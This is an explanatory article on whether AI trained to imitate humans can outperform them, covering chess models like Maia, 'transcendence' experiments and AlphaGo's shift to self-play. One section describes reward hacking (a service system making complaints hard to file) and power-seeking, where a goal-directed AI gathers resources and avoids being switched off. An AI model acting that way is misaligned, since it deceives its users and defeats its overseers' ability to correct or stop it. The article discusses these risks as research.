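# Can AI exceed human performance by imitating human reasoning instead of optimising for a goal?

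## What imitation and optimisation mean, and why imitation seems to have a ceiling

In imitation learning, an AI system learns to act by predicting what a demonstrator would do. The demonstrator may be a person, a crowd of people or another program. Goal-directed optimisation instead favours whatever actions score well on a stated objective, whether or not anyone would have taken them. Its two main forms are reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system to make actions more likely when they lead to higher reward, and search, which compares many possible actions by their predicted results before choosing one. Optimisation has produced machines far stronger than any person at chess and Go. It has also produced machines that exploit flaws in the objectives people wrote for them, so some researchers would like to get better-than-human decisions from imitation. The difficulty is that a copy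 of a human ought to be about as good as a human.

Given a position from a chess game between two club players, Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, searches through possible continuations, scores the positions they lead to and plays the move with the best prospects. Maia, a program introduced in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020), instead plays the move that a person would probably play. Its designers borrowed the network design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman chess by playing against itself, and trained Maia on human games from the website Lichess, with 12 million games for each of nine bands of playing strength.

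Maia matched the human player's move 46% to 53% of the time. Stockfish matched it 33% to 41% of the time, and Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, 46% at best. Adding search to Maia made its predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate. Maia also predicted people's blunders better than Leela did, which is useful for modelling people but not for playing well. Twelve million games of self-play are enough to take Leela from random moves to a superhuman rating.

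The network design does not explain the difference. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) used one design both to predict human moves and to play strong chess. Trained on human games, it predicted 57.1% of human moves on a test where the original Maia got 51.6%. Built into Leela, it added over 100 points of Elo, the standard scale of playing strength. However, the Leela network also learned by prediction, with the moves that an engine's search had favoured in self-play as its targets. Copying a superhuman source can give superhuman play, so the hard case is when every source is human.

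### The two objectives

Write $s$ for a situation, $a$ for an action, and $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ for the probability that a system with adjustable parameters $\theta$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$. Given a set $D$ of recorded situations and the demonstrator's actions in them, the basic form of imitation learning solves

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big].$$

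In words: make the demonstrator's recorded actions as probable as possible. Nothing in the formula measures whether those actions were any good. Reinforcement learning solves

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $R$ is the reward at each step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In words: act so that the total reward is as high as possible on average. Here the actions are the system's own, and no demonstrator appears.

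Suppose that in one chess position, club players choose a quiet move 70% of the time and a sacrifice 30% of the time. The quiet move wins half of all games and the sacrifice wins 60%. A third move, which nobody considers, would win 75%. A system trained to imitate the players matches them perfectly when it chooses the two moves in the same proportions, and it then wins 53% of games, as they do. A system trained to win does best by always playing the third move. To find that move, it has to try it, or predict its consequences well enough to know that it is worth trying.

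### The ceiling argument

The informal argument is that a perfect copy takes the same actions as its source with the same probabilities, so it gets the same results in the same circumstances.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a version for many demonstrators at once. Suppose $k$ experts $f_1,\dots,f_k$ each supply an equal share of the answers to every kind of input. The system that best fits the pooled data is then their average, $\bar f = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i f_i$. Expected reward is linear in these probabilities, so

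$$R(\bar f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i)\;\le\;\max_i R(f_i).$$

An average cannot exceed its largest member. The proof holds even if the learner has unlimited data and complete freedom to fit them, so a bigger model or a longer training run would not help. It does depend on the experts contributing equal shares of the data. If stronger experts answered more often on the inputs that suited them, the pooled data would favour the right expert for each input, and Zhang and colleagues leave open that a plain imitator could then outperform the best expert.

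In practice, imitators often fall short of the ceiling. A small mistake puts the system in a situation the demonstrator never faced, where it has no example to follow and makes a larger mistake. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), a survey, treats these compounding errors as a central weakness of direct imitation and says that an imitator is not generally meant to produce better solutions than its expert. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which covers the safety of purely predictive systems, says there is no reason to believe that pure imitation would make a model generalise beyond the abilities of the people it copies.

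The ceiling applies to behaviour, however, and a network may hold more than is visible in its behaviour. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a successor to Maia that takes a player's rating as an input and plays at that level. The study collected over a million positions in which the model blunders when set to a low rating but finds the best move when set to a high one. Simple classifiers reading the network's internal state detected 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, with about 96% accuracy, and almost equally well at every rating. Retraining only the final layer, which turns that internal state into a move, raised best-move accuracy at the lowest settings from 14.4% to 82.8%.

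So an imitator of weak players can contain most of what stronger play requires. But Maia-2 had also learned from strong players, the researchers had picked positions that its high-rating setting already solved, and they retrained the layer on the correct moves. They recovered good human play from the model's imitation of bad human play. The experiment cannot show whether the model also contained the ability to play better than its best demonstrators.

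### Ways past it

The proof applies to a system that makes the same choices its sources made in the same circumstances. Every proposal for getting past the ceiling changes at least one part of this setup.

Removing errors is the most modest way for an imitator to exceed the people it copies. Suppose someone knows the answer to every four-option question but picks at random one time in five. She scores 85%, and a copy that always gives her most frequent answer scores 100%. The corresponding adjustment in a language or chess model is to lower the "temperature", a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its most probable output. Zhang and colleagues proved that this is enough to beat a single expert whose mistakes are uniformly random, and the chess models they trained outplayed the people in their data when the temperature was lowered. The method fails when people share the same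 mistakes. In the made-up position above, a model that always chooses the most common move always plays the quiet one, and its win rate drops from 53% to 50%.

A system can also combine specialists. If each expert is right in one area and guesses everywhere else, the guesses are spread across different answers, so the most common answer is right in every area. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that explicitly estimates how good each demonstrator is in each situation and learns mostly from what each does well. It beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings across robot control, simple grid worlds and chess, and the policy it learned could outperform even the best demonstrator.

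An imitation can be given more time, or run as many copies, without changing the way it reasons. A person might have an afternoon to decide where to build a factory. A faithful copy of her reasoning might run for the equivalent of a year, or a thousand copies might each work on one part of the question and report back. The ceiling argument doesn't apply to these cases, because nobody has measured what the person would decide with a year and a thousand assistants. But nobody has such a copy either, and small errors of imitation can build up far more over a year than over an afternoon.

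People can often recognise a good plan that they could not have drawn up. A developer can therefore train a system on people's evaluations of proposed actions instead of on their actions, and can give the evaluators AI help as the proposals get harder to assess. The limit is then what the evaluators can recognise. But the system now selects actions for a high score, so it is optimising again, with a person's opinion as the objective.

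Inverse reinforcement learning, as Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe it, estimates the reward function that would explain an expert's behaviour. Ordinary RL can then pursue that reward, sometimes more successfully than the expert did. But if the estimated reward makes her behaviour look nearly perfect, it leaves little to improve on. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) addresses this by ranking demonstrations from worse to better, learning a reward from the ranking and extrapolating past the best example. The gain over the demonstrator then comes from optimising an estimate of what she wanted, so it depends on how accurate that estimate is.

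These routes lead to different kinds of superiority. An imitator can be faster and cheaper than a person, and available at any hour, without making better decisions. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis count such gains among the main practical reasons to use the technique. Removing errors goes further because the system plays consistently well, though people already play each of its moves. When a system combines the skills of several specialists, no single person knew everything it does, but somebody knew each part. Finding a move that nobody considers, like the third move in the example, is a different achievement, and optimisation does it by trying things and keeping what works.

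Imitation would have to make new discoveries the way people do, by thinking for longer or seeing further, which is why the proposals about time, copies and judges matter most. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests another possibility, a model that predicts people who do not exist yet and so produces work that no human in its data could have done. Such a model would still be limited to what some conceivable human could do, but that limit is loose, since it allows for everything people will ever discover.

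### Why goals worry researchers

Optimisation works well, and the case for avoiding it rests on two dangers. The first is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not want. This hardly comes up in chess, because the designers want the system to win and that is the objective, but it comes up immediately in a business. Suppose a company rewards a customer-service system for each complaint closed without a follow-up. The system can score well by solving problems or by making follow-ups hard to file, and RL strengthens whichever method scores higher. A system that imitated the company's staff would obstruct customers about as often as the staff do.

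The other danger comes from what researchers call instrumental subgoals. Money, computing power and continued operation help with nearly any large aim, so a system that plans well towards such an aim has a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, even if nobody mentioned either. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) tries to make this argument formal for trained systems. Many different goals would have earned the same rewards during training. The paper assumes that the system ends up with one of these at random, and argues that incentives to seek power are then likely and help to predict bad behaviour in new situations. The paper acknowledges that the random draw is a simplification, but the conclusion depends heavily on it, because real training may strongly favour some goals over others. The danger also depends on the system having aims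 that are large and long-term enough to make extra resources worth having.

Both dangers therefore depend on how goal-directed a system is, which is a matter of degree. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, Rohin Shah (2019) disputed the assumption that any superintelligent machine must be maximising something. People usually defend this assumption with coherence arguments, according to which an agent with preferences can be exploited unless it maximises expected utility (a numerical measure of how much it prefers each outcome). Shah replies that these arguments apply only to agents that already have preferences. However intelligent a program is, it can select actions without searching over them and rating their consequences.

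Whether a system is goal-directed depends on how it picks its actions, since some utility function fits any behaviour. In the discussion under the essay, Adrià Garriga-Alonso remarked that one fits even a rock, if the rock's aim is to obey the laws of physics, and Shah agreed. Shah sorted systems into three kinds. Those that optimise a known, definite utility function are clearly goal-directed, and those that maximise no simple function are not. The third kind are uncertain about their objective and learn about it from people. He was unsure what to call these, since the goal drives the machine's actions but belongs to somebody else, and he had the same doubt about imitation learning. His doubt seems right, because people pursue goals, and a system that predicts them well in unfamiliar situations probably has to work out what would serve those goals.

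Systems also differ in how far ahead they plan. One alternative in Shah's essay is a collection of limited AI services, in which one spends an hour producing a plan and another carries out the next step and leaves instructions for its successor. Each service may pursue a goal for its hour, but none optimises over the long term. Shah claimed only that nobody knew enough to rule such systems out, not that he knew how to build them safely. He also expected superintelligent systems to be goal-directed by default, because that is economically efficient.

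Wei Dai replied that he was "about equally pessimistic" about both approaches, and gave three advantages of goal-directed agents. First, existing theory might one day help people reason rigorously about their safety. Second, they are efficient without further work, whereas an alternative has to be both safe and efficient, and competition may push it back towards goal-directedness. Third, they can avoid some human failings, such as values that drift or that others manipulate, whereas any design that keeps consulting people inherits those failings.

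Shah mostly accepted the list but was more optimistic. He thought an adequate informal solution would very likely be enough, and that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is less efficient than it looks. He also objected to the point about human failings, arguing that a machine's goal has to come from people with those failings anyway. Wei Dai answered that the goal could come from an idealised version of them. Shah suggested that real people could choose to defer to that version, but Wei Dai pointed out that somebody might corrupt them before they did. Shah granted that a goal-directed machine aimed at idealised humans could solve that problem, and that it was unclear whether a machine without goals could.

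## A chess model that outplayed the people it learned from

Zhang and colleagues call it transcendence when an imitator performs better than every demonstrator in its training data. They looked for it in chess, where skill is easy to measure, by training three models on the games of average and weak players. Two of the models played better than anyone they had learned from, but the third, which had learned from stronger players than the other two, did not.

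### The experiment

The training data came from about a billion games that people played on Lichess between January and October 2023. Each model trained only on games between players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. An average player is rated around 1500, so none of the models learned from anyone much better than average.

The models were transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, with 50 million adjustable parameters each. They learned to predict the next character in games written as text in standard chess notation, without being given the board position, the rules or the players' ratings. The text included each game's result, but training rewarded accurate prediction, not winning.

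The researchers rated the models by having them play three weakened levels of Stockfish. They first estimated the levels' ratings at about 1550, 1840 and 2140, based on several hundred games against three of the Maia bots on Lichess. Each model then played 100 games against each level. A model had five attempts to produce a legal move, and lost the game if all five failed.

The result depended on temperature. At a temperature of 1, where a model chooses moves in the proportions it has learned, none of the three exceeded its cap. At 0.001, where it nearly always plays its most probable move, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500. The model capped at 1500 played at roughly the level of the players it learned from.

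The weakest model's gain of nearly 500 points is much larger than the uncertainty in the ratings. Ratings against weakened engines might not carry over exactly to games against people, but the Maia bots, which play people on Lichess, show the same effect. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues reported that every version of Maia plays above the level of its training games. The lowest version learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 but plays at about 1500, an observation that Zhang and colleagues say inspired their study. The Maia paper compares this version to a committee of players rated 1100 to 1200 whose individual mistakes average out.

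### Why a low temperature works like a vote

A trained model assigns a probability $p(a)$ to each possible move $a$. Sampling at temperature $\tau$ replaces these probabilities with

$$p_\tau(a)=\frac{p(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/\tau}}.$$

At $\tau=1$ nothing changes. As $\tau$ falls towards 0, the gaps between likely and unlikely moves widen, until the most probable move gets all the probability. (Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula with the same limit.)

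Suppose three players face the same position. Each finds the good move half the time and otherwise plays a blunder that the other two never play. A model trained on equal numbers of their moves gives the good move a probability of 50% and each blunder 16.7%. At a temperature of 0.5, the good move's probability rises to 75%. At 0.25 it rises to 96%, and at zero the model always plays the good move.

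At a temperature of 1, the ceiling proof applies, so the same model could not have beaten the best of the three players. It in effect picks one of them at random before each move and plays what that player would play, so its expected score is the average of theirs.

At a low temperature, the model plays whichever move has the most support across all the players, instead of copying one player picked at random. This is why Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote. The vote counts how often each player would choose each move, not just each player's favourite, which can change the result. Suppose two players each find the good move 40% of the time. The other 60% of the time, one plays blunder A and the other plays blunder B. If each voted only for their favourite move, the good move would get no votes. In the pooled data, it wins with 40%, against 30% for each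 blunder.

The rule backfires when people make the same mistake. If all three players choose the same tempting blunder 60% of the time and the good move 40%, the blunder is the more common move in the pooled data. A model that simply imitates the players makes the good move 40% of the time, but at a temperature of zero it never does.

Zhang and colleagues therefore proved that a low enough temperature beats the best demonstrator if and only if always choosing the most probable answer in the pooled data also beats that demonstrator. As in the ceiling proof, they assumed equal shares and unlimited data, and they also assumed that every situation in the test could have come up in training.

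That last assumption fails early in a real chess game, because most positions after about move 15 have never occurred before and so nobody has voted on them. The model has to use similar positions to estimate what its players would have done. Zhang and colleagues found that the network's internal states grouped positions partly by who was winning, which suggests that it had learned something general enough to support such estimates. The proof still explains the chess result only by analogy, because the vote in a new position is among predicted moves that no player made.

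Lowering the temperature also helped several language models, with between 163 million and 7 billion parameters, answer questions about Wikipedia passages more accurately. This fits the explanation, but it isn't evidence of transcendence because the researchers didn't compare the models with the people who wrote their training text.

### Why the gains stopped at 1500

To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers took 100 games that the model capped at 1000 had played at near-zero temperature against Stockfish level 1. For each move, they drew 100 alternatives from the same model at a temperature of 1 and used Stockfish to estimate how each choice changed the chance of winning. The low temperature raised that chance by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. The gain was small in many positions but more than 5 points in some. The model also played Stockfish's first choice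 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6% at a temperature of 1.

We would expect this if weak players mostly choose reasonable moves but lose games through occasional blunders. When different people blunder in different positions, a vote removes most of the blunders. The model still isn't strong. Stockfish estimated the model's average chance of winning at about 40% against a level of Stockfish close to the human average.

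The model capped at 1500 gained nothing from this, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the players it learned from were not diverse enough. In their account, a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. To test the idea, they measured how widely players spread their choices over the legal moves in common positions. The spread was greatest among players rated below 1000, smaller below 1300 and smallest below 1500.

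The pattern fits their explanation, but it consists of only three data points. The measure also covers only positions that occur more than 100 times in a sample of a million games. These are mostly openings and endgames, whereas many decisive blunders come in between. A wide spread of moves also doesn't guarantee that the right move will have more support than the wrong ones, as the vote requires, because that depends on whether people make the same mistakes.

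Chess players of similar strength often make the same mistakes. Anderson and colleagues give an example of a tempting but wrong pawn move that their models predict people will keep playing until they reach a rating of around 1500. Even when someone makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be taken, Maia predicts the exact blunder more than a quarter of the time. If a model can predict a mistake, similar players tend to share it, so a vote among them is unlikely to remove it. Shared mistakes may keep all three models near 1500, although nobody has tested this directly.

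Studies of other groups also suggest that shared errors limit accuracy. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), which pools the answers of several language models, cites a finding that human groups are more accurate when their members' judgements are less correlated, even after allowing for how accurate each member is. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had groups of language models discuss tasks ranging from estimating quantities in images to forecasting sports results. Discussion made the groups more accurate than pooling independent answers, but only when they contained different models rather than clones of one.

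Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can devise solutions that a human expert could not.

### Denoising, selection and generalisation

An imitator can also combine its sources in ways other than a vote. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls voting skill denoising and distinguishes it from skill selection and skill generalisation. In skill selection, the imitator follows whichever source is competent on the question. In skill generalisation, it combines knowledge from several sources to answer a question that none of them could.

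They tested all three in an invented world of about 25,000 people, places and other entities, linked by some 54,500 facts. A language model had made up the names, so the facts couldn't have appeared in the tested models' earlier training data. Simulated experts, each with a different mix of true and false beliefs, wrote short paragraphs about this world. The researchers trained a language model on the paragraphs and had it complete facts such as where somebody died.

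In the denoising test, every expert knew the same fraction of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model completed more than 80% correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts', as the ceiling proof predicts.

Even without a lower temperature, an imitator can beat its best source through selection, when people write more about the subjects they know best. Suppose that a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 30% of medical ones, and a doctor does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of each, both score 60%. If each writes half the answers in both subjects, the imitator also scores 60%. If each instead writes 80% of the answers in their own field, the imitator scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. If each writes only 20% of the answers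 in their own field and 80% in the other's, it scores 42%.

For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues proved that a plain imitator can outperform both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[(r_x(a)-r_x(b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big]>0,$$

where $r_x(a)$ is how well expert $a$ does on question $x$ and $g(a\mid x)$ is the probability that an answer to $x$ in the data came from $a$. In words, the expert who is better on a question must, on the whole, also be the one who answers it more often.

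Their selection experiment was meant to show that selection still works when non-experts share a misconception and a vote would fail. It gave each expert different areas of knowledge, covering 1% or 10% of the facts in total, and varied how closely the experts kept to what they knew when they wrote. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate, and its accuracy improved as the experts kept more closely to their own subjects. But the paper does not make clear whether the simulated non-experts gave the same wrong answers. If they didn't, voting may have contributed to the result.

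*Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes a more deliberate form of selection, in a chess system made of models trained on the games of individual grandmasters and a router that chooses which of them to use. Against Stockfish's weakest setting, the combined system scored 15.0 points more than the model it was built from, while the best single-player model gained 11.5. The system also beat versions of the same size whose parts had learned from randomly shuffled games, so part of the gain came from dividing the games by player. But the best single-player model scored only 65.6 against an opponent that a grandmaster would beat almost every time, and the combined system's extra 3.5 points still left it far below grandmaster level.

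Generalisation was much harder. The test used two-step questions such as "What award did the screenwriter of this film receive?", where one expert knew who wrote the film and another knew who had won the award. The training data included 80,000 two-step questions whose two facts belonged to the same expert, so the model could learn the format. The model got nearly all the single facts right, but it correctly answered only 34% of the questions that combined facts from different experts. A statistical shortcut that combined no facts scored 20%. Rewording the single facts in more varied ways raised the model's score to 37%.

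Abreu and colleagues suggest that an imitator might learn to combine facts because training favours simple solutions. A network could memorise the answer to every two-step question, which takes one stored entry per question. Or it could store each fact once and look up two in sequence, which takes one entry per fact plus some fixed overhead for chaining them. Combining becomes simpler when the training questions outnumber the facts by more than that overhead. In the experiment, 80,000 questions against 54,500 facts would seem to be enough unless the overhead is very large, but the model still failed on most of the new questions. Its accuracy also rose steadily with the number of examples, without the jump that a change of strategy might produce. So the argument seems to be at best part of the explanation.

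Writing down the intermediate step helped far more. When the model named the screenwriter before giving the award, it answered over 60% of the questions correctly. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalisation back into selection, because each step is a question that some expert could answer.

They also say that their framework doesn't cover skill discovery. Even in the two-step questions, both facts were somewhere in the training data, and the model only had to combine them. This leaves open whether an imitator could produce ideas that aren't in its training data in any form.

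### When imitators should beat people

Two years before the taxonomy, Tom Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, had worked out a similar set of conditions with a simple model of questions and answers. He began by separating four things that "superhuman" might mean:

| Sense | The imitator's average error is no larger than that of |
| --- | --- |
| Weak | a typical person |
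| Medium | everyone's answers averaged together |
| Strong | the best single person |
| Super-strong | whoever does best on each separate question |

Transcendence is close to the strong sense. The imitator of the lawyer and the doctor reaches it, since 78% is better than 60%, but not the super-strong sense, because the lawyer still answers 90% of legal questions correctly. Cunningham argues that reducing noise and combining specialists can easily produce the first three kinds of superiority. For the super-strong kind, he thinks an imitator needs to interpolate between people, have better prior assumptions than they do, or use their tacit knowledge.

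Cunningham's example of interpolation works roughly like this. One estate agent has seen a house with a garden and a garage sell for £300,000, and a similar house with only the garage sell for £260,000. Another agent has also seen the first sale, and has seen a similar house with only the garden sell for £270,000. Neither agent knows the price of a similar house without a garden or a garage. A model trained on both agents' records can infer that the garden adds £40,000 and the garage £30,000, so the house should sell for £230,000. This inference is right only if the two effects add up, which Cunningham's mathematical model assumes throughout. He had no clear real example, but he noted that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could answer questions in Catalan although only 0.02% of its training text was in Catalan. It could presumably tell a Catalan speaker things that no Catalan speaker knew.

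The same model shows when imitation does worse. If one person writes down everything she has observed, and the computer starts from the same assumptions, it ends up with her beliefs. If she writes down only part of it, the computer does worse than she does on what she left out. If people write confidently about subjects they don't understand, the computer learns a blend of good and bad answers and does worse than each person on the subject that person understands. Cunningham concludes that language models work as well as they do because people tend to write about what they know. He expects the models to do badly on subjects where the most talkative people are the least accurate, such as conspiracy theories.

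Better prior assumptions could help an imitator find patterns that its sources missed. Suppose its training data include centuries of astronomical records containing a cycle that no astronomer has noticed. If someone asks where Venus will be on a given date, a good imitator should give an astronomer's answer, mistakes included. But if it has to complete a record that begins "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it should predict the observation itself, which could follow the hidden cycle. The model could therefore contain knowledge that no human has, even though its answer to a direct question doesn't show it. This remains a thought experiment, since Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model outperforming people in this way.

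Tacit knowledge lets people recognise a persuasive argument or an attractive picture that they could not have produced. Cunningham says that using these judgements is one way an imitator can beat humans, though he accepts that language models trained on people's ratings are no longer purely imitative.

In 2023 Cunningham found little evidence of superhuman performance from imitation, partly because many tests could not have detected it. If a human labeller's answer to "Is there a dog in this picture?" is treated as correct, a program that spots a dog the labeller missed is marked wrong. He suggested testing with new photographs of known subjects, or with blurred copies of pictures whose contents people had already identified. Games don't have this problem, because the rules determine who has won. A program can also learn a game from its own wins and losses, so he doesn't count self-play as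 imitation.

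## Go programs before and after they stopped copying humans

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 board, each trying to control more of it than the other. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every continuation. DeepMind's AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional on the full-sized board, began by learning from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and became much stronger. The researchers measured the parts of both programs separately, so we can see how much copying people contributed.

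### AlphaGo

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo was built in stages. In the first stage, which was pure imitation, a network learned to predict the next move in 160,000 games between strong amateurs, ranked 6 to 9 dan on the KGS Go server. It correctly predicted 57.0% of moves in positions outside its training data, up from a previous best of 44.4%.

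This network had an Elo rating of 1517 when it played alone, without looking ahead. Crazy Stone, a commercial program with a KGS rank of 6 dan, had a rating of 1929 in the same tournament. The network therefore seems to have been weaker than the weakest players it had learned from, although one program's rank is a rough way to link Elo ratings to KGS ranks.

In the second stage, the researchers trained a copy of the network by reinforcement learning. The copy played against earlier versions of itself and was rewarded for winning. After a day, it won more than 80% of its games against the original. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that simulates 100,000 continuations before each move. The best earlier network trained only by imitation had won 11% against Pachi.

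AlphaGo also needed a second kind of network, to estimate who was winning. When the researchers trained one on the human games, it memorised the results, and its error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. There were too few human games for this purpose, so the researchers had the RL network generate 30 million more by playing against itself, and they took one position from each. The error was then about 0.23 on both the training positions and new ones.

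The last stage was tree search, which explores possible continuations from the current position, mostly the promising ones. Adding search and the position-evaluating network raised AlphaGo's rating from 1517 to 2890 on one machine and 3140 on many. The multi-machine version beat the European champion Fan Hui, whose rating was 2908, 5–0 in October 2015, though he won two of five faster informal games. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

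Human games still contributed to AlphaGo's strength. When the researchers replaced the imitation network with a much simpler move predictor, the single-machine version's rating fell to 2077. They also found that the imitation network guided the search better than the RL network did, although the RL network was the stronger player. They attributed this to people considering a varied set of promising moves, while RL concentrates on the single best one. AlphaGo thus used imitation to decide which moves to examine and optimisation to choose among them. Its search could overrule human preferences, whereas some later systems deliberately keep the search close to human play.

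### AlphaGo Zero

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, removed the human games altogether. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. It overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol after 36 hours, and after 72 hours it won a match against that version by 100 games to nil. The researchers then trained a larger network for 40 days. Its ratings are on a scale anchored to the earlier tournament:

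| Player | Human games in training | Search | Elo rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo's imitation network | Yes | No | 1517 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | No | No | 3055 |
| AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui | Yes | Yes | 3144 |
| AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | Yes | Yes | 3739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | Yes | 4858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | Yes | 5185 |

The most direct test of imitation compared two networks of the same design, each trained for three days. One learned from self-play, and the other learned to predict moves in the KGS amateur games. On a separate set of professional games, the human-trained network predicted 54.3% of the moves and the self-play network predicted 49.0%. But within the first 24 hours of training, the self-play program was beating a similar program built on the human-trained network.

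Maia and Stockfish show the same split in chess. Surprisingly, the self-play Go network, which had no human games in its training, agreed with professionals on about half their moves, presumably because many professional moves are good ones that any strong player would find. It was also better at predicting who won the professional games, with an error of 0.177 against 0.207 in the paper's table, although the comparison is reversed in the paper's text.

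This comparison is weakened by the human-trained network having learned from amateurs. A network trained on professional games might have played better. AlphaGo Master gives some idea of what human games can contribute at the top level. It had the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, and it beat leading professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Zero then beat it by 89 games to 11. That doesn't prove the human games did harm, because Master also relied on hand-written features that AlphaGo Zero lacked. Master does show that a program can start by copying people and still go far beyond them once it trains to win.

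During training, AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals use, but it eventually chose previously unknown variations over them. It learned about "ladders", a pattern of captures that can run across the whole board, only late in its training, whereas human beginners learn about them early.

### One round of the training loop

AlphaGo Zero's network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Suppose that it gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The search then runs a series of simulations, each of which follows one line of play from the current position. At every step it takes the move with the highest value of

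$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the average result the search has found after that move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. $P$ is the network's probability for the move, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ sets how much the search explores. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates who is winning, and the search includes that estimate in the average for every move that led there. If a simulation reaches the end of the game, the search uses the actual result instead.

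Most of the early simulations try move A because the network gives it the highest probability. Suppose they find a strong reply to A, and the averages settle at 0.06 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.25 for C. With $c=1$, the search would divide 100 simulations into roughly 20 for A, 70 for B and 10 for C, since the formula then gives each move a value of about 0.34 or 0.35. C's average is close to B's, but C gets far fewer visits because the network initially gave it a low probability.

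The shares of visits, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, become the network's training targets. The program picks its next move at random in those proportions and continues until the game ends and the rules determine the winner. (Later in each game it always takes the most visited move.) Training then adjusts the network to reduce

$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a),$$

where $z$ is the actual result, $v$ is the result the network predicted, $\pi$ is the search's move probabilities and $p$ is the network's. (The full formula also penalises large parameters.) The second term is the imitation objective from the first section, with the search as the demonstrator. In the example it starts at 1.18 and would fall to 0.80 if the network matched the targets exactly. A single update goes only a small part of the way.

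In the next round the network gives B a higher probability, so the search can spend more of its simulations on the replies to B. If those replies reveal a flaw, the visits shift again, and the training targets change with them. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move. A new network was used to generate self-play games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the best network so far.

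The network learns to choose moves by copying the search, not by training directly on which moves won. The search is better than the network because it looks ahead. But looking ahead is useful only if the program can tell good positions from bad ones, and at the start the network's estimates are random. The first reliable information comes from finished games, which are scored by the rules of Go. The network learns from those results which positions tend to lead to wins, and this makes the next search slightly better than chance and therefore worth copying. Without the results, the search would only average the network's guesses, and the network would learn to reproduce those averages.

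### Why the loop gets past the ceiling

A few months earlier, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, had published much the same method under the name expert iteration, in which the search is the expert and the network is its apprentice. They tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides, and measured the copying and the searching separately.

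The first expert was a plain tree search that judged positions by playing random moves to the end of the game, 10,000 times per move. The apprentice learned from 100,000 of its decisions and then from three more batches of the same size. For these later batches, the researchers took positions from the apprentice's own games and used the expert to choose a move in each. This deals with the compounding errors of ordinary imitation, because the apprentice gets examples from the situations its own mistakes lead to. A human demonstrator could rarely choose moves for several hundred thousand positions.

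The finished apprentice won 87 of 162 games against the search it was trained to imitate, so the two were about equally strong. When the researchers used the apprentice to guide the search, the combination won 97% of its games against the original search. Doubling the number of simulations in the original search gave a win rate of only 56%.

Anthony and colleagues note that the expert's strength is an upper bound on the apprentice's in each round. So the ceiling from the first section still applies to every act of copying, and the program improves because the search raises the ceiling before the next copy. (Amplification, a proposal for extending human reasoning, uses the same loop without an external reward.)

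They also tested whether a network should copy only the expert's chosen move or the way the expert divided its visits among all the moves. The two networks predicted the expert's choices about equally well, but the one trained on the division of visits was about 50 Elo points stronger. The division shows which mistakes matter, because confusing two moves does little harm when the expert visits them almost equally often.

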